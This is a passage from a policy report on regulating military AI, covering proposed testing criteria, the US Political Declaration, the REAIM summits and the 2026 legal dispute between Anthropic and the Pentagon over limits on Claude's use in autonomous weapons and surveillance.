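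The second condition covers decision-support systems, which the September definition in Geneva mostly leaves out. Maven and Lavender would probably qualify, but older weapons such as the Harpy would not, because they follow simple, fairly predictable rules. Rajan and Badman also want AI researchers involved at every stage of regulation. A researcher might ask, for example, whether a program trained on vehicles in forests has been tested on vehicles in a desert.

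Their first condition has a weakness when applied to flash wars, because two forces can escalate through very simple rules, as the booksellers' pricing programs did. An air-defence system that answers every incoming drone with two of its own needs no machine learning. Regulators who used these criteria alone could closely inspect the target-recognition software and never examine the rule that decides how many drones to send back.

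Americans for Responsible Innovation would require suppliers to document their tests, representative training data and the software's known failure modes before the Pentagon signs a contract. The group warns that waiting makes this harder, because programmes gain supporters and armies come to depend on equipment they have. It also proposes a five-second minimum for a human decision, but commanders could waive it, and they are the people under the most pressure to go faster.

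Other governments have mostly adopted broader principles. According to Mishra and colleagues, Britain and India have published principles for military AI that resemble the Pentagon's, while China has issued a general position paper but no comparable principles. The European Union's AI Act excludes systems made only for military use.

### Voluntary declarations

The United States launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy in 2023, and Horowitz counts 60 countries that have endorsed it. They agree to conduct legal reviews of weapons, test them throughout their service lives, train the people who use them and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly. The first draft also called for human control over nuclear weapons, but the final version dropped that provision. China and Russia have not endorsed the declaration, and it has no means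 of enforcement.

If two members clashed, the declaration's most useful commitment would be the off switch, provided the link to the weapons worked. The declaration would help more before a crisis, by giving officers a reason to insist on testing. It would help least in a confrontation between the United States and China or Russia, where the danger of a flash war is greatest.

The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The first was held in The Hague in February 2023 and the second in South Korea in September 2024, according to Peace Magazine's *Road Ahead on Autonomous Weapons*, which criticizes such discussions for avoiding the need for clear regulation of autonomous weapons. Spain hosted the third in February 2026. All three produced non-binding texts. The counts below come from Reuters.

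| Summit | Governments that backed the text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, 2024 | About 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, 2026 | 35 of the 85 attending | No | No |

The texts became more specific over time, which may explain some of the losses. A government can easily endorse a call to use AI responsibly, but endorsing a list of principles on testing and command invites questions about its own weapons. Horowitz and Scharre warned in 2021 that a broad code of conduct could weaken efforts to agree on narrower measures, and that disagreements could lead countries to set up rival talks.

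The 35 signatories can still apply the principles to each other. An Australian defence paper in The Forge argues that middle powers can do much to limit escalation caused by automation. Middle powers buy weapons, host allied forces and take part in joint exercises, so they could make compatible stand-down rules a condition of flying together, but they cannot make up for the lack of agreement between the largest powers.

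### Anthropic and the Pentagon

An AI company can try to restrict how a military uses its models. Anthropic, whose Claude model was part of Maven during the war with Iran, sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk, which lets it keep a supplier's products out of military contracts.

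According to CNAS, the Pentagon believes it needs the most capable AI without guardrails to stay ahead of its competitors. Its supporters can add that elected governments, not companies, should decide how a country fights within the law. A commander also has to know that software will work in battle, whatever its maker thinks of the war. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has warned about weapons that choose whom to kill on their own. The company has also argued that today's models are not reliable enough to do this, and that a supplier may decline to sell for a use it considers unsafe.

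The Pentagon made the designation under two laws, and courts have ruled differently on each. In August 2026, a federal court in California found that one version was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld the other 2–1. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) reports that the company requested a rehearing on 13 October. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

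The court's concern applies more to a company's technical control over a model than to the terms of its contract. If a company can alter or disable a model while an army is using it, a hacker might be able to do the same, as might a foreign government that puts pressure on the company. A contract clause gives nobody that power. The Pentagon could remove much of the security risk by running a fixed copy of the model on its own computers. It could still promise not to connect that copy to autonomous weapons.

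Even if Anthropic wins, its restriction would cover only part of the danger. It would stop an army from using Claude to choose and attack targets without human involvement. But Claude could still help produce a thousand strike proposals a day for officers who have seconds to check each one, because a person would formally approve every strike. The restriction also would not affect the response rules of a swarm that uses no language model.

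The Pentagon can also buy from another company. Google, Meta and OpenAI used to prohibit military use of their models, as Mishra and colleagues note, but all three have since lifted those bans. A restriction by one company can delay a use the army wants and draw public attention to it. For the restriction to last, every supplier's contract would have to include it, and only a law or a Pentagon rule could require that.
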